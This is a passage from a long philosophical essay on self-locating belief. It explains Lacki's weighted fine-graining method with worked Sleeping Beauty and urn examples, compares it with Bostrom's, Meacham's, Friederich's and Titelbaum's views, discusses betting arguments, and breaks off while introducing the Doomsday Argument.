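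Lacki's next version, "rebooted" SSA with fine-graining, removes the dependence on order. Whenever you learn something about your location, you return to your original credences and apply all your data again, averaging only over the locations still possible. In SB-B′, once you know it is Monday, only one location remains in each microhypothesis. Your credence in Long with Strategy A returns to its full 1/4, and your credence in Short stays at 1/2 whichever fact you learned first.

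But this version still gives every open location an equal share and every other location none. Evidence that makes Monday more likely than Tuesday without ruling out Tuesday can't change the shares. You also have to decide which news is about your location and which is about the world, and some news is about both.

### A table of provisional credences

WFG replaces the equal shares with weights that you recalculate from your data. You can picture a table with a row for each microhypothesis and a column for each location. Lacki's calculation then has four steps.

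1. Fill in the table. The entry p(μ, i) is the provisional credence of microhypothesis μ at location i. It is proportional to the credence you would have in μ if you were sure of being at i. Usually you give μ its full prior credence P(μ) at every location it contains, and 0 everywhere else.
2. Update each entry separately. When you get data D, multiply by the probability that an observer at that location would get D if μ were true:

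   new p(μ, i) = old p(μ, i) × P(D | μ, i)

3. Work out the weight of each location, which is its column's share of the whole table:

   w(i) = [the sum of p(μ, i) over all μ] ÷ [the sum of p(μ, j) over all μ and all locations j]

4. Average each row. Your credence in μ is proportional to

   [the sum of w(i) × p(μ, i) over the locations i in μ] ÷ W(μ)

   where W(μ) is the total weight of the locations that exist in μ. Divide each result by the sum of the results for all rows, so that your credences add up to 1.

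To find your credence in a macrotheory, you add up the credences of its microhypotheses.

The table also tells you where you probably are on the assumption that a particular microhypothesis is true. For that you divide each entry in its row by the row's total:

ξ(μ, i) = p(μ, i) ÷ [the sum of p(μ, j) over all locations j]

You read credences about physics down a column and credences about location across a row. The weights combine the rows into a single set of credences about location. Lacki assumes finitely many columns and only sketches how the method might extend to an infinite universe.

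In Lacki's table, a microhypothesis with two locations has its full credence at both, whereas an ordinary joint distribution would split that credence between them. The entries can therefore add up to more than 1. Dividing by W(μ) in the last step stops the extra entries from counting as extra support.

Lacki acknowledges that the result is not strictly Bayesian, because the final credences don't always come from applying Bayes' theorem to the previous ones.

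### Sleeping Beauty with one run

The smallest useful table is for SB-B, in which there is only one run and you don't know its length. Each theory has a single microhypothesis with a prior credence of 1/2. Short contains only Monday, while Long contains Monday and Tuesday.

| | Short, Monday | Long, Monday | Long, Tuesday | Weight of Monday | Weight of Tuesday | Credence in Short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
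| On waking | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| After learning that it is Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |

On waking, the Monday column adds up to 1 and the Tuesday column to 1/2, which gives weights of 2/3 and 1/3. For Long, the weighted sum is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, and dividing by the total weight of its locations, which is 1, leaves 1/2. For Short, the weighted sum is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Only Monday exists in Short, so you divide by Monday's weight of 2/3 and get 1/2, which means the two theories start equal.

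Without the division, Short would have 1/3 and Long 1/2, so your credence in Short would start at 2/5. If a Long run lasted n days, your credence in Short would start at 2/(n + 3), so with a trillion days you would be almost certain of a Long run as soon as you woke. The weights of 2/3 and 1/3 are the credences about the day that follow from SIA, but the division prevents larger populations from raising your credence in a physical theory, as they would under SIA alone.

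It also matters that you average the entries without rescaling them. Long's entry for Tuesday is 1/2, even though someone who knew it was Tuesday would be certain of Long. If you first rescaled each column to add up to 1, your credence in Short would start at 3/7.

Now the researchers tell you it is Monday. An observer on Monday was certain to learn this whatever the length of the run, so both Monday entries stay at 1/2. An observer on Tuesday couldn't have learned it, so the Tuesday entry falls to 0. The weights on Long's Monday and Tuesday entries move to 1 and 0. Long's average is therefore 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 0 = 1/2, and Short's is still 1/2. The Tuesday entry doesn't lower Long's average because it no longer has any weight.

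### Two people and an urn

An urn contains either one ball, numbered 1 (theory Small), or two balls, numbered 1 and 2 (theory Large). You have credence 1/2 in each theory. Two participants each draw a ball, and the first puts theirs back before the second draws. You are one of them, but you don't know whether you drew first or second, or what the other person drew. Unlike the guests at the cosmology conference, you don't have names to tell the participants apart.

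Small has one microhypothesis, in which both people draw ball 1. Large has four, one for each possible pair of draws, with a prior credence of 1/8 each. Every microhypothesis contains both locations, so before you draw ball 1, each column adds up to 1 and the weights are equal.

| Microhypothesis | Entry at each location before you draw | First to draw, afterwards | Second to draw, afterwards | Weighted average |
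|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: 1, then 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Large: 1, then 1 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Large: 1, then 2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/16 |
| Large: 2, then 1 | 1/8 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Large: 2, then 2 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns now add up to 3/4, so the weights remain 1/2 and 1/2. Small keeps its 1/2 and the Large microhypotheses total 1/4, so your credence in Small rises to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3, the same as if you had been the only person to draw. The naive rule would have given 4/7, because three of the four Large microhypotheses contain someone who draws ball 1.

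The number of participants makes no difference. If the urn held one or ten balls and a hundred people drew in an unknown order, drawing ball 1 would leave Large with a tenth of its credence in every column. Your credence in Small would therefore be 10/11.

### Why one datum counts against a theory and the other doesn't

You can tell whether a datum will count against a theory by picking a location and checking how much of the theory's credence there remains after the datum. In the urn problem, half of Large's credence remains whether you drew first or second. The ball was equally improbable given Large in either position, so learning your place in the queue couldn't undo the reduction.

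In SB-B, all of Long's credence remains on Monday and none on Tuesday. You use "It is Monday" to pick the column, and within that column "It is Monday" was certain given either theory. SSA also treats the day as if you had drawn it from an urn. In WFG, a draw is a physical event that could have gone differently for the same person at the same location, whereas Monday's waking could not have been Tuesday's.

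Supporters of SSA can accept the arithmetic and still reject the table. If you divide Long's credence between its two days from the start, the entries are 1/2 for Short and 1/4 for each day of Long, and deleting the Tuesday entry raises Short to 2/3. The dispute is therefore about the first step, which assigns Long's full credence to each day. Lacki argues that if you were sure it was Monday, and had no other evidence, you would consider Short and Long equally likely. That is plausible if you have known the day all along. A follower of David Lewis, who thinks that learning it is Monday favours Short, would say that Beauty's case is different because she learned the day after being unsure of it.

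### How a theory recovers its credence

To update a single joint distribution, you multiply each entry by a likelihood, which is never more than 1, so no entry grows. After you rescale, a theory can gain credence only because its rivals lost a larger share of theirs. In WFG, a theory can also gain because the weights move to columns where it lost less.

SB-B′ shows how. The four microhypotheses have entries of 1/4 in the Monday column, and the two Long ones also have entries of 1/4 in the Tuesday column. When you hear Heads, three entries survive: Short with Strategy A on Monday, Long with Strategy A on Monday, and Long with Strategy B on Tuesday. The weights stay at 2/3 for Monday and 1/3 for Tuesday. Short's average is 1/4 after you divide by Monday's weight. Long with Strategy A gets 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and Long with Strategy B gets 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. These add up to 1/4, so Short and Long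 are equal and the indication effect is gone. (The two strategies are unequal within Long because all the theories share one set of weights. Lacki also considers giving each theory its own.)

You then learn that it is Monday, and Monday's weight rises to 1. The average for Long with Strategy A is now 1 × 1/4 = 1/4, up from 1/6, although its entry for Monday hasn't changed. Long with Strategy B drops to 0. Short still has 1/4, so your credence in each length remains 1/2, as it would if you had learned the day first. Under the equal average, your credence in Short was 2/3 at this point.

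### News about the world and your location at once

Lacki's second urn problem shows that WFG, unlike the "rebooted" version, doesn't require you to sort your data into news about your location and news about the world. The problem has two urns, with one participant at each. You know that one urn contains only ball 1 and that the other contains balls 1 and 2, but you don't know which urn is yours. The person at the small urn must draw ball 1, so the only two microhypotheses are that the person at the large urn draws ball 1 and that they draw ball 2. Each microhypothesis starts with an entry of 1/2 in both columns.

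You draw ball 1. This eliminates only the entry in which you are at the large urn and its ball is number 2. The small urn's column still adds up to 1 and the large urn's now adds up to 1/2, so you should have credence 2/3 that you are at the small urn.

Your ball is also evidence about the other person's draw. If you were certain of being at the small urn, your credence that both of you drew ball 1 would stay at 1/2, because you would learn nothing new from your own ball. If you were certain of being at the large urn, it would be 1. By Lacki's formula, the microhypothesis in which both draw ball 1 has an average of 1/2, and the other has 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. Your credence that both drew ball 1 is therefore (1/2) ÷ (5/6) = 3/5. Ordinary conditionalization on four equally likely possibilities would instead give 2/3.

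### When WFG agrees with other rules

Lacki identifies several cases in which the formula reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating. In one, you already know everything about the physical world, so the table has only one row and the weights are your credences about where you are in that world. SB-A is such a case because both runs take place, so WFG gives the uncontroversial answers there.

If each microhypothesis contains only one location you might occupy, you multiply its entry by that location's weight and then divide by the same weight. The weights cancel, leaving Bayes' theorem. In SB-C, for example, a Long run wakes you on only one of its two days.

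The weights also make no difference if each row began with equal entries and your data would be equally probable at every location within each microhypothesis. You can then update your credence in each microhypothesis without considering where you are.

Now suppose your data leave several locations open and give them equal weights. W(μ) is then proportional to the number of open locations in μ. Dividing by W(μ) has an effect similar to that of Bostrom's Observation Equation, which divides the credence in each possible world by the number of observer-moments in it that are in your reference class. WFG becomes SSA with fine-graining, applied only to the open locations. You don't have to choose this reference class, because a location drops out of it when its column falls to 0.

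Bostrom also lets the reference class change as people learn more. In one thought experiment in *Observation Selection Theory*, a machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the machine creates one person with a black beard and one with a white beard. If it lands tails, it creates only the person with a black beard. Everyone spends an hour in the dark and then an hour with the lights on. Suppose you see that your beard is black. If all observer-moments belong to one class, your credence in heads should be 1/3. If the observer-moments in which someone knows their beard is black form a class of their own, your credence stays at 1/2.

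Bostrom argues that you may use separate classes because you lose a fact as well as gain one when the lights come on. "I am now in the dark" stops being true, and simple conditionalization on the colour of your beard ignores this. On this argument, separate classes are permissible but not required. In WFG, the two rooms correspond to Monday and Tuesday in SB-B, so the table gives 1/2 both before and after the lights come on.

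Bostrom's chapter also includes a weighted version of the equation. The weights allow for interpretations of quantum mechanics on which some observer-moments have a larger measure than others, or for the view that clearer and more intense experiences should count more. They describe the observer-moments themselves, whereas in WFG the weight of a location depends on the theories you are considering and on your data, so it changes as you learn.

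### Why the weights belong to locations

Each column in the table represents a location, and its occupant can vary from row to row. Lacki says that the weights represent only our location, not what we are. The occupant's characteristics and observations are part of the microhypothesis.

This is how a datum can count against a microhypothesis even if someone in it observes that datum. In one row of the first urn problem, the first person draws ball 2 and the second draws ball 1. You drew ball 1, so if this row is true, you drew second. But drawing first has a weight of 1/2, because that location is compatible with your data in other rows. Half the weight therefore falls on an entry of 0, which halves the row's credence. If each row had its own weights, all of this row's weight would go to the person who drew ball 1, and the row would keep its credence of 1/8. Your credence in Small would then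 be 4/7, which is the naive rule's answer.

The arrangement also avoids Bostrom's objection that you can't test theories of a very large universe if your reference class contains only observers you can't distinguish from yourself. In WFG, you can start with locations whose occupants all have your present memories, and the table still includes what would happen next at each location.

Suppose two equally credible cosmologies contain the same thousand freak brains with your memories, and one of them also contains an evolved observer with those memories. The evolved observer is certain to see a stable world for the next minute, but each freak brain has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so. If you then see a stable world, Lacki's formula raises your credence in the cosmology with the evolved observer from 1/2 to 0.997. SSA, applied to all the observers with your memories, would raise it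 to only 0.67. Lacki treats the faster shift as an advantage. The shift is faster because a small likelihood reduces both the entries for the freak brains and the weights of their locations. The formula doesn't solve the problem of freak brains in general, since with a billion of them the credence would barely move from 1/2.

### Weights on whole trajectories

More precisely, Lacki attaches the weights to trajectories, the paths through time that an observer might be following, because observers have histories. The difference matters in a version of SB-B with two people, Alice and Bob. The researchers wake one of them on Monday and, if the run is Long, the other on Tuesday. Nobody knows who is woken first. Alice finds herself awake in the experiment.

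Suppose Alice and Bob existed before the experiment and remember their earlier lives. Each of them might wake on either day, so there are four possible trajectories. Alice is certain to wake if the run is Long, but she wakes in only one of the two Short microhypotheses. Three microhypotheses are therefore consistent with her waking, and the formula gives them equal credence. Two of the three are Long, so Lacki concludes that Alice's credence in a Long run should be 2/3.

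Now suppose the researchers create each person on the day of waking. Nobody has an earlier life, so the only trajectories are Monday's and Tuesday's. As before, Alice's waking eliminates the Short microhypothesis in which Bob wakes. But in each surviving Long microhypothesis, part of the weight falls on the day when Bob is awake, so her credence in a Long run stays at 1/2.

There is a good reason to treat the cases differently. If Alice existed on Sunday, she could have slept through the whole experiment and found this out afterwards. But if the researchers had never created her, she could not have found that out. Supporters of SIA would see less difference between the cases, because they treat existing at all as evidence in much the same way.

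### The reply to Friederich

Weights on single locations also help with the objection that Srednicki and Hartle's xerographic distributions can express ignorance of your location even after you learn where you are. Friederich (2017), in *Resolving the observer reference class problem in cosmology*, illustrates the objection with Bostrom's dungeon of ninety blue cells and ten red ones. If a prisoner learns that her cell is blue, this does not rule out the uniform distribution over all hundred cells, although that distribution still gives a probability of 0.1 to her being in a red one.

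Friederich's remedy is to update the distribution itself. The probability of each blue cell rises from 1/100 to 1/90, and that of each red cell falls to 0. A prisoner who can't decide between several distributions can first combine them into a weighted average.

Lacki replies that each weight in WFG corresponds to a distribution that gives one location probability 1. When the prisoner learns that her cell is blue, the ten weights on red cells fall to 0 and the other ninety rise to 1/90, so no remaining distribution gives any probability to a red cell. This answers the objection, but when the physical facts are settled, the calculation is the same as Friederich's.

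The two approaches differ when theories imply different sets of observers. Friederich multiplies the credence in each theory by the credence in being a particular observer if that theory is true. In SB-B this divides Long's credence between its two days, so learning that it is Monday would raise the credence in Short to 2/3. He prevents many such unwelcome shifts by restricting the reference class to the observers you could be, given your background information. This excludes Jovians, for example, because we already know that we are human. The restriction doesn't prevent the shift in Beauty's case, because when she wakes she could be on either day of a Long run.

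## Does the weighting break the ordinary rule for updating beliefs?

In SB-B, where there is one run and you don't know its length, WFG gives you a credence of 1/2 in a Short run when you wake, and the same credence after you learn that it is Monday. These are the double halfer's answers to Sleeping Beauty, and they conflict with conditionalization, the ordinary rule for updating beliefs. Under that rule, when you learn E and nothing else, your new credence in a theory is your old credence that the theory and E are both true, divided by your old credence in E.

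Suppose you wake with credences of 1/2 in Short-and-Monday, 1/4 in Long-and-Monday and 1/4 in Long-and-Tuesday. If you then learn that it is Monday, conditionalization raises your credence in Short from 1/2 to (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. Dividing Long's half unevenly between the two days would still raise it, unless you put the whole half on Monday, and then you would already have been sure of the day.

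The conflict looks worse when there are more wakings. *Sleeping beauty should remain pure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers an experiment in which Beauty is woken a million times if the coin lands tails. A double halfer who learns that this is her first waking has ruled out 99.9999 per cent of the situations she might have been in if the coin landed tails, yet her confidence in tails does not fall.

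### Where the weighted average departs from the rule

Lacki accepts that WFG is not strictly Bayesian, but the conflict is narrower than it first appears. He defines your credence in a theory, given that you are at a particular location, as the theory's share of that location's column. In SB-B, the Monday column contains 1/2 for Short and 1/2 for Long, so on waking, your credence in Short given that it is Monday is 1/2, not 2/3. When you learn that it is Monday, your credence in Short becomes 1/2, as conditionalization requires for this update.

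WFG breaks a different rule of probability. Under that rule, your overall credence in Short should be the average of your credences in it at each location, weighted by how likely you are to be there. Monday has a weight of 2/3, and Short's share of the column is 1/2 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday. The average is 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 0 = 1/3, which is Elga's answer. WFG divides this by Monday's weight to get 1/2.

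As a result, you can get two different sets of credences from the same table:

| Method | Short, Monday | Long, Monday | Long, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| By rows: credence in the theory × the day's share of its row | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| By columns: weight of the day × the theory's share of its column | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

In an ordinary probability distribution, the row and column methods would agree. Here, only the row method fits a credence of 1/2 in Short, and only the column method fits a weight of 2/3 on Monday.

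### Bostrom's hybrid model

In *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, Bostrom (2007) defends the double halfer's answers to the original problem and calls his view the hybrid model. He wants Beauty's credence in heads to be 1/2 when she wakes, because answering 1/3 resembles the Presumptuous Philosopher's reasoning, and also after she learns the day, because of a bet.

In this example, Beauty knows that it is Monday, and the researchers are about to toss a fair coin ten times. If it lands heads every time, she wins $1,000 and the experiment ends. Otherwise she loses $100,000, and the researchers wake her on a million more days, erasing her memory each time. The chance of ten heads is 1 in 1,024, so she should obviously refuse the bet. On David Lewis's view, however, learning that this is the first waking is very strong evidence for the shorter experiment. Bostrom calculates that her credence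 in ten heads would rise to 99.8 per cent, so she would expect to gain about $800 from the bet.

Bostrom argues that his answers don't violate conditionalization if we describe Beauty's evidence fully. She might be in any of five situations rather than three. In three of them she doesn't know the day: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, and tails and Tuesday. In the other two, the researchers have told her it is Monday, and the coin lands heads in one and tails in the other.

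When she wakes, she gives the three uninformed situations credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Her credence in heads, supposing that she is uninformed and it is Monday, is therefore 2/3. Once the researchers tell her the day, she is no longer uninformed, so this figure doesn't apply to her. She also had no earlier credence in heads on the supposition that she was informed, because she knew she wasn't, and calculating one would have meant dividing by zero. Her earlier credences therefore don't settle what she should believe now, and she is free to choose 1/2.

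This argument might prove too much. Everyone who learns something stops being uninformed, so if that alone were enough to escape conditionalization, the rule would never constrain anybody. Bostrom says that in ordinary cases we can ignore the change of situation because it has no bearing on the hypothesis. He doesn't offer a general test for when it matters, and he describes his arguments as tentative. They show at most that Beauty is permitted to answer 1/2 both times. The bet on ten heads doesn't show that she should, because a thirder would refuse it too.

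This defence isn't available to WFG. Its columns are paths through time, so Beauty is in the same Monday column before and after the announcement, and she updates the entries there by Bayes' theorem. The two views also give her different credences when she wakes. Supposing it is Monday, her credence in heads is 2/3 on Bostrom's view and 1/2 on Lacki's.

### Meacham's compartmentalized rule

Meacham (2008), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Dynamics of De Se Beliefs*, reaches the same answers with a different updating rule. (*De se* beliefs are self-locating beliefs.) His compartmentalized conditionalization starts from hypothetical priors, which are the credences you ought to have with no evidence at all. You then follow three steps:

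1. Rule out every centred world (a possible world with a marked person and time) that is incompatible with your present evidence.
2. Divide your credence among the possible worlds that still contain at least one open centred world, in proportion to the priors of those possible worlds.
3. Divide each possible world's credence among its open centred worlds, in proportion to their priors.

When Beauty learns that it is Monday, she rules out Tuesday in the tails world. The tails world remains possible, so her credence in it stays at 1/2.

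Meacham argues for the compartmentalized rule with an example about watching a clock. Suppose that at 9:00 you have credence 1/2 in each of two possible worlds, A and B. At 9:01, the possibilities "A at 9:00" and "B at 9:00" are replaced by "A at 9:01" and "B at 9:01". If you condition your priors directly on centred worlds, that rule alone doesn't require your credences in the new pair to match those in the old one, so your credence in A could jump to 0.9 merely because a minute has passed. A special principle could prevent this, but the compartmentalized rule doesn't need one, because A and B remain possible throughout.

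He also thinks that both rival answers lead to absurd beliefs. Suppose you have a credence of one in a million that somebody is steadily creating brains in vats with exactly your experiences. On the principles behind Elga's answer, that credence passes 1/2 after about a million brains and then approaches 1. Now suppose a reliable enemy promises to create a huge number of these brains at midnight and destroy them at one o'clock. On Lewis's answer, your credence that she is carrying out her threat stays the same at midnight but falls at one o'clock. With enough brains, you would be nearly certain in the morning that she hadn't done it.

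The argument about the clock also works for WFG, since a path through time doesn't end when the clock changes. But WFG doesn't follow the principle that your credence in a possible world changes only when you rule worlds out. In Lacki's problem with two urns, your credence that both people drew ball 1 is 3/5 after you draw yours. If you then learn that you are at the small urn, it falls to 1/2, although both possible worlds remain open. WFG therefore allows information about your location to change a credence about physics, as long as it does so through the weights. Under Meacham's rule, the credence would have been 1/2 all along.

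Meacham admits that his rule has a problem. Suppose that if the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes in a black room on Monday and a white one on Tuesday. If it lands heads, a second toss decides the colour of Monday's room. When she sees a black room, she rules out half of the heads worlds but none of the tails worlds, so her credence in heads falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Seeing a white room would lower it by the same amount. Meacham replies that such shifts occur only with an artificial set of possibilities, in which tails guarantees that somebody sees each colour.

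This is close to the indication effect that led Lacki to abandon his naive rule. That rule agrees with Meacham's when each microhypothesis determines what everyone sees. Averaging solves the problem in SB-B′, where the reports could come in either order in a Long run, but not here, where the order of the colours is fixed given tails. By Lacki's formula, Beauty's credence in heads falls to 1/3 if she sees a black room and to 3/7 if she sees a white one. The first change has a reasonable explanation. If the room is black, she knows that it is Monday, and Monday's room was certain to be black given tails but only half likely to be given heads. It is much harder to explain why her credence in heads should fall whichever colour she sees.

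### A second coin

Titelbaum (2012) objects to double halfers by adding a second toss to the original experiment. The researchers toss one fair coin on Monday night to decide whether to wake Beauty on Tuesday, and another on Tuesday night that has no effect on when she is woken. When she wakes, what should her credence be that *today's* coin will land heads?

There are three cases:

- Monday's coin lands heads, which has probability 1/2. Beauty wakes only on Monday, so today's coin is certain to land heads.
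- Monday's coin lands tails and Tuesday's lands heads, which has probability 1/4. Today's coin lands heads only if today is Tuesday. If she thinks the two days equally likely, her credence in this is 1/2.
- Both coins land tails, which has probability 1/4. Today's coin can't land heads.

A double halfer's credence that today's coin will land heads is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0 = 5/8. It is above 1/2 as long as she has any credence in being at the Tuesday waking of the second case. A thirder has credence 1/3 in heads-and-Monday and 1/3 in Tuesday, when the coin has an even chance of landing heads, so her credence that today's coin will land heads is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2.

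Titelbaum imagines the researchers handing Beauty the coin to toss herself. The coin is fair, and how it lands has no influence on her present condition, yet she is more than 50 per cent confident of heads. Lewis's view also implies a credence of 5/8 in heads, but this is particularly awkward for double halfers because, on Titelbaum's understanding, their main reason for saying 1/2 is that being woken and put to sleep shouldn't affect a credence about a fair coin.

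Joel Pust replied in 2023 that thirders have a similar problem. Each coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, but Beauty can't set her credence in heads at 1/2 for both Monday's coin and today's, so everyone has to depart from the chance of at least one coin. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, answers that thirders can explain why they depart from the chance of Monday's coin. Beauty knows that either it is Monday or Monday's coin landed tails. If she had been dreaming and unsure whether the researchers would wake her, learning this would have raised her credence in tails. She has no comparable evidence about today's coin. Double halfers have to say that her evidence justifies departing from the chance of today's coin but not of Monday's, and Ackermans says that nobody has given a good argument for this.

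A double halfer could accept 5/8 and explain it as the fraction of Beauty's wakings on which that day's coin lands heads, averaged over possible experiments. The thirder's 1/2 comes from pooling the wakings from many experiments, which gives experiments with two wakings more influence. The two sides already disagree about whether to pool them. The objection also has less force in SB-B, where no chance process determines the length of the run and the credence of 1/2 expresses only ignorance.

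In Titelbaum's case, WFG gives 5/8 by rows. By columns it gives 2/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/2, because the coin has an even chance of landing heads on either day. The second answer resembles a proposal by Peter Lewis (not David Lewis) in *Credence and self-location* (2010). He argues that Beauty's credence in heads should be 1/2 but that her credence in "heads and it is Monday" should be 1/3. He denies that an ordinary proposition about the world is just a special kind of centred one, so he doesn't think the two figures conflict. But Beauty is certain that if the coin landed heads, it is Monday, and on his view she would still have to be more confident of heads than of "heads and it is Monday".

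### Bets

Some betting arguments support 1/3. Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. At 50 cents a ticket, she gains 50 cents if it lands heads and loses a dollar if it lands tails, because then she wakes twice and buys two tickets. On average she loses 25 cents per experiment. She breaks even when a ticket costs a third of a dollar, which suggests that her credence in heads should be 1/3.

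Halfers reply that a fair price need not match a credence when the number of bets depends on the result. In Bostrom's example, you are 90 per cent confident that the trillionth decimal digit of pi is not 7, and a stranger offers you an even $1 bet that it isn't. But if the digit is 7, you have to make the same bet a hundred times. You should refuse, since you would lose $9.10 on average, but your credence should still be 90 per cent.

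The price Beauty is willing to pay for a ticket also depends on her theory of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, she considers only the effects of today's purchase. Under evidential decision theory, she also treats today's choice as evidence of what she does on the other day, since she will reason the same way on both days. She therefore expects that if the coin lands tails, she will buy either two tickets or none.

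| Credence in heads | Highest price under causal decision theory | Highest price under evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

If she could choose a policy on Sunday, she would buy tickets at any price below a third of a dollar. A halfer who reasons evidentially and a thirder who reasons causally both do this. A thirder who reasons evidentially counts the second waking twice, once in her credence and once in her expected losses, so she turns down profitable tickets at 25 cents. The argument from repeated tickets therefore supports 1/3 only if we already accept causal decision theory.

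Bostrom also considers a Dutch book against his own view, a set of bets that each seem fair but together guarantee a loss. A bookie takes the same drug as Beauty, so he knows no more than she does. Each time they wake, he offers a bet in which she wins $10 if it is Monday and the coin lands heads, loses $20 if it is Monday and the coin lands tails, and neither wins nor loses if it is Tuesday. Her credences are 1/2 in heads and Monday, 1/4 in tails and Monday, and 1/4 in tails and Tuesday. Her expected gain is therefore 1/2 × $10 − 1/4 × $20 = 0, so the bet seems fair.

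Later on Monday, after both of them have learned the day, he offers her an even bet of $15 on tails. This also seems fair to a double halfer. But she now loses $5 overall however the coin lands. If it lands heads, she wins $10 and loses $15, and if it lands tails, she loses $20 and wins $15.

Bostrom says Beauty should refuse the first bet because she would agree to it twice if the coin landed tails. This is less convincing than his example about pi, because the extra bet on Tuesday costs her nothing. Evidential decision theory gives her a better reason to refuse. If she accepts the bet today, she also accepts it on Monday, whatever day it is now. Accepting therefore means winning $10 or losing $20 with equal probability, an average loss of $5. A double halfer who reasons causally can't use this argument. Evidential reasoning may not be safe either, since the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer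 argued in 2015 that another set of bets exploits Beauties who use it.

Bostrom also partly blames the loss on the drug, since erasing someone's memory makes her less rational. If he is right, we may learn little about self-location from these bets. Meacham (2010), in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*, similarly suggests that Sleeping Beauty mixes self-location with unrelated issues that we should address separately.

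Lacki mentions that some bets favour odds of 1/3, but he doesn't connect WFG to a theory of choice. Someone who acted on the row credences and reasoned causally would accept the bookie's bets and lose money. With the column credences, she would expect to lose $3.33 on the first bet and would refuse it. She would then be betting like a thirder while claiming credence 1/2 in Short.

### Running the experiment again

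If you are a double halfer and don't know which run of the experiment you are in, your credence before you learn that it is Monday also depends on the number of runs. Suppose each run is equally likely to be Short or Long. Your credence that this run is Short is 1/2 if there is one run and 5/12 if there are two, and it approaches 1/3 as the number grows. The result of conditionalizing on "it is Monday" also changes with the number of runs, but your credence after you learn that it is Monday is always 1/2.

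| Number of runs | Credence in Short on waking | Result of conditionalizing on Monday | Double halfer's answer on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.417 | 0.588 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.517 | 0.500 |
| Very many | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The conflict with conditionalization is therefore largest for a single run and disappears as the number of runs grows. Double halfers can accept the thirder's answer for a long series of runs. They deny only that it applies to a single run, where either all the wakings belong to a Short run or none do.

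Critics can object that an extra run next week shouldn't affect what you believe about this one. Bostrom would reply that the extra run affects which wakings exist. With two runs, the same world may contain one Short waking and two Long ones, and you could be at any of the three.

But the reply has a strange result, because you can know in advance that your credence will rise whatever you are told. Suppose there are two runs in consecutive weeks, and the researchers tell you which week it is but not which day. If they say it is the first week, you no longer need to consider the second run, and your credence that this run is Short rises from 5/12 to 1/2. The same happens if they say it is the second. Similarly, any report of the sham coin raised the credence in Long under Lacki's naive rule. A thirder's credence would stay at 1/3.

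A defender of WFG can say that this case is less troubling because your credences about the physical world don't change. You give each of the four possible sequences of Short and Long a credence of 1/4 both before and after you learn the week. Only your credence about "this run" changes, and "this run" means whichever run you are in.

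## Does the Doomsday Argument survive the weighting?

In SB-B, where there is one run and you don't know its length, WFG leaves your credence in a Short run at 1/2 when you learn that it is Monday. Learning your birth rank is much like learning the day of the week, so WFG should also block the Doomsday Argument, according to which our low birth rank implies that humanity will probably end fairly soon. The argument has an interval version and a Bayesian version, which have different weaknesses.

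### Gott's interval

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott set out the interval version in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). It relies on the Copernican principle, the idea that your location isn't special. If you come across something at a random point in its existence, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are seeing it in the middle 95 per cent of its history. At the start of that stretch, 1/40 of the history is past and 39/40 is still to come. At the end, it is the other way round. So with 95 per cent confidence:

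past duration ÷ 39 < future duration < past duration × 39

Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, applies the rule to our species, which he takes to be 200,000 years old. He predicts that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

He also reports tests of the rule. On the day his 1993 paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. Forty had closed by 2007, all within the predicted limits. He also applied the rule to the 313 world leaders in power that day. Of the 312 cases that were settled, the rule was right in 295, or 94.55 per cent.

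Gott wouldn't use the rule at a wedding, because the guests are there to see the start of the marriage. He also wouldn't apply it only to the youngest dogs in a group, although he expects it to succeed for about 95 per cent of dogs of all ages. This is a problem for the prediction about humanity, because the rule's success with a mixed collection doesn't show that it gives the right odds for one member whose age you know. We also have no records of other intelligent species that we could use to judge whether humanity, at 200,000 years, is young or old. Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, finds "a grain of truth" in the rule but denies that it can predict as universally as Gott claims.

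### The Noonday parable

Lacki presents a more basic objection as a parable. A student asks a teacher how many people are yet to be born. The teacher replies that, by the Copernican principle, we can't be at the centre of history, so the number still to come can't be close to the number already born. Since 109 billion people have been born so far, the teacher is 95 per cent confident that the number to come is not between roughly 100 and 120 billion, but says it could be countless trillions or zero.

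The teacher's reasoning is as valid as Gott's. If the fraction of all human births that have already happened is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, it has a 5 per cent chance of falling in any given band of width 0.05. Gott excludes a band split between the two ends, and the teacher excludes one in the middle. Someone else could exclude one around 1/3. Each method is right 95 per cent of the time, and with enough of them you could exclude every possible future. Even if living near the beginning of history feels strange, that is no reason to expect a short future.

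### The Bayesian version

Brandon Carter and John Leslie's version of the Doomsday Argument compares theories about how many people will ever live, using SSA with all humans as the reference class, and doesn't mention special times. In *Doomsday and Objective Chance*, Thomas (2021) gives an example in which humanity has a 1/2 chance of ending after 100 billion people and a 1/2 chance of ending after 100 quadrillion. You then learn that you are the 70 billionth person.

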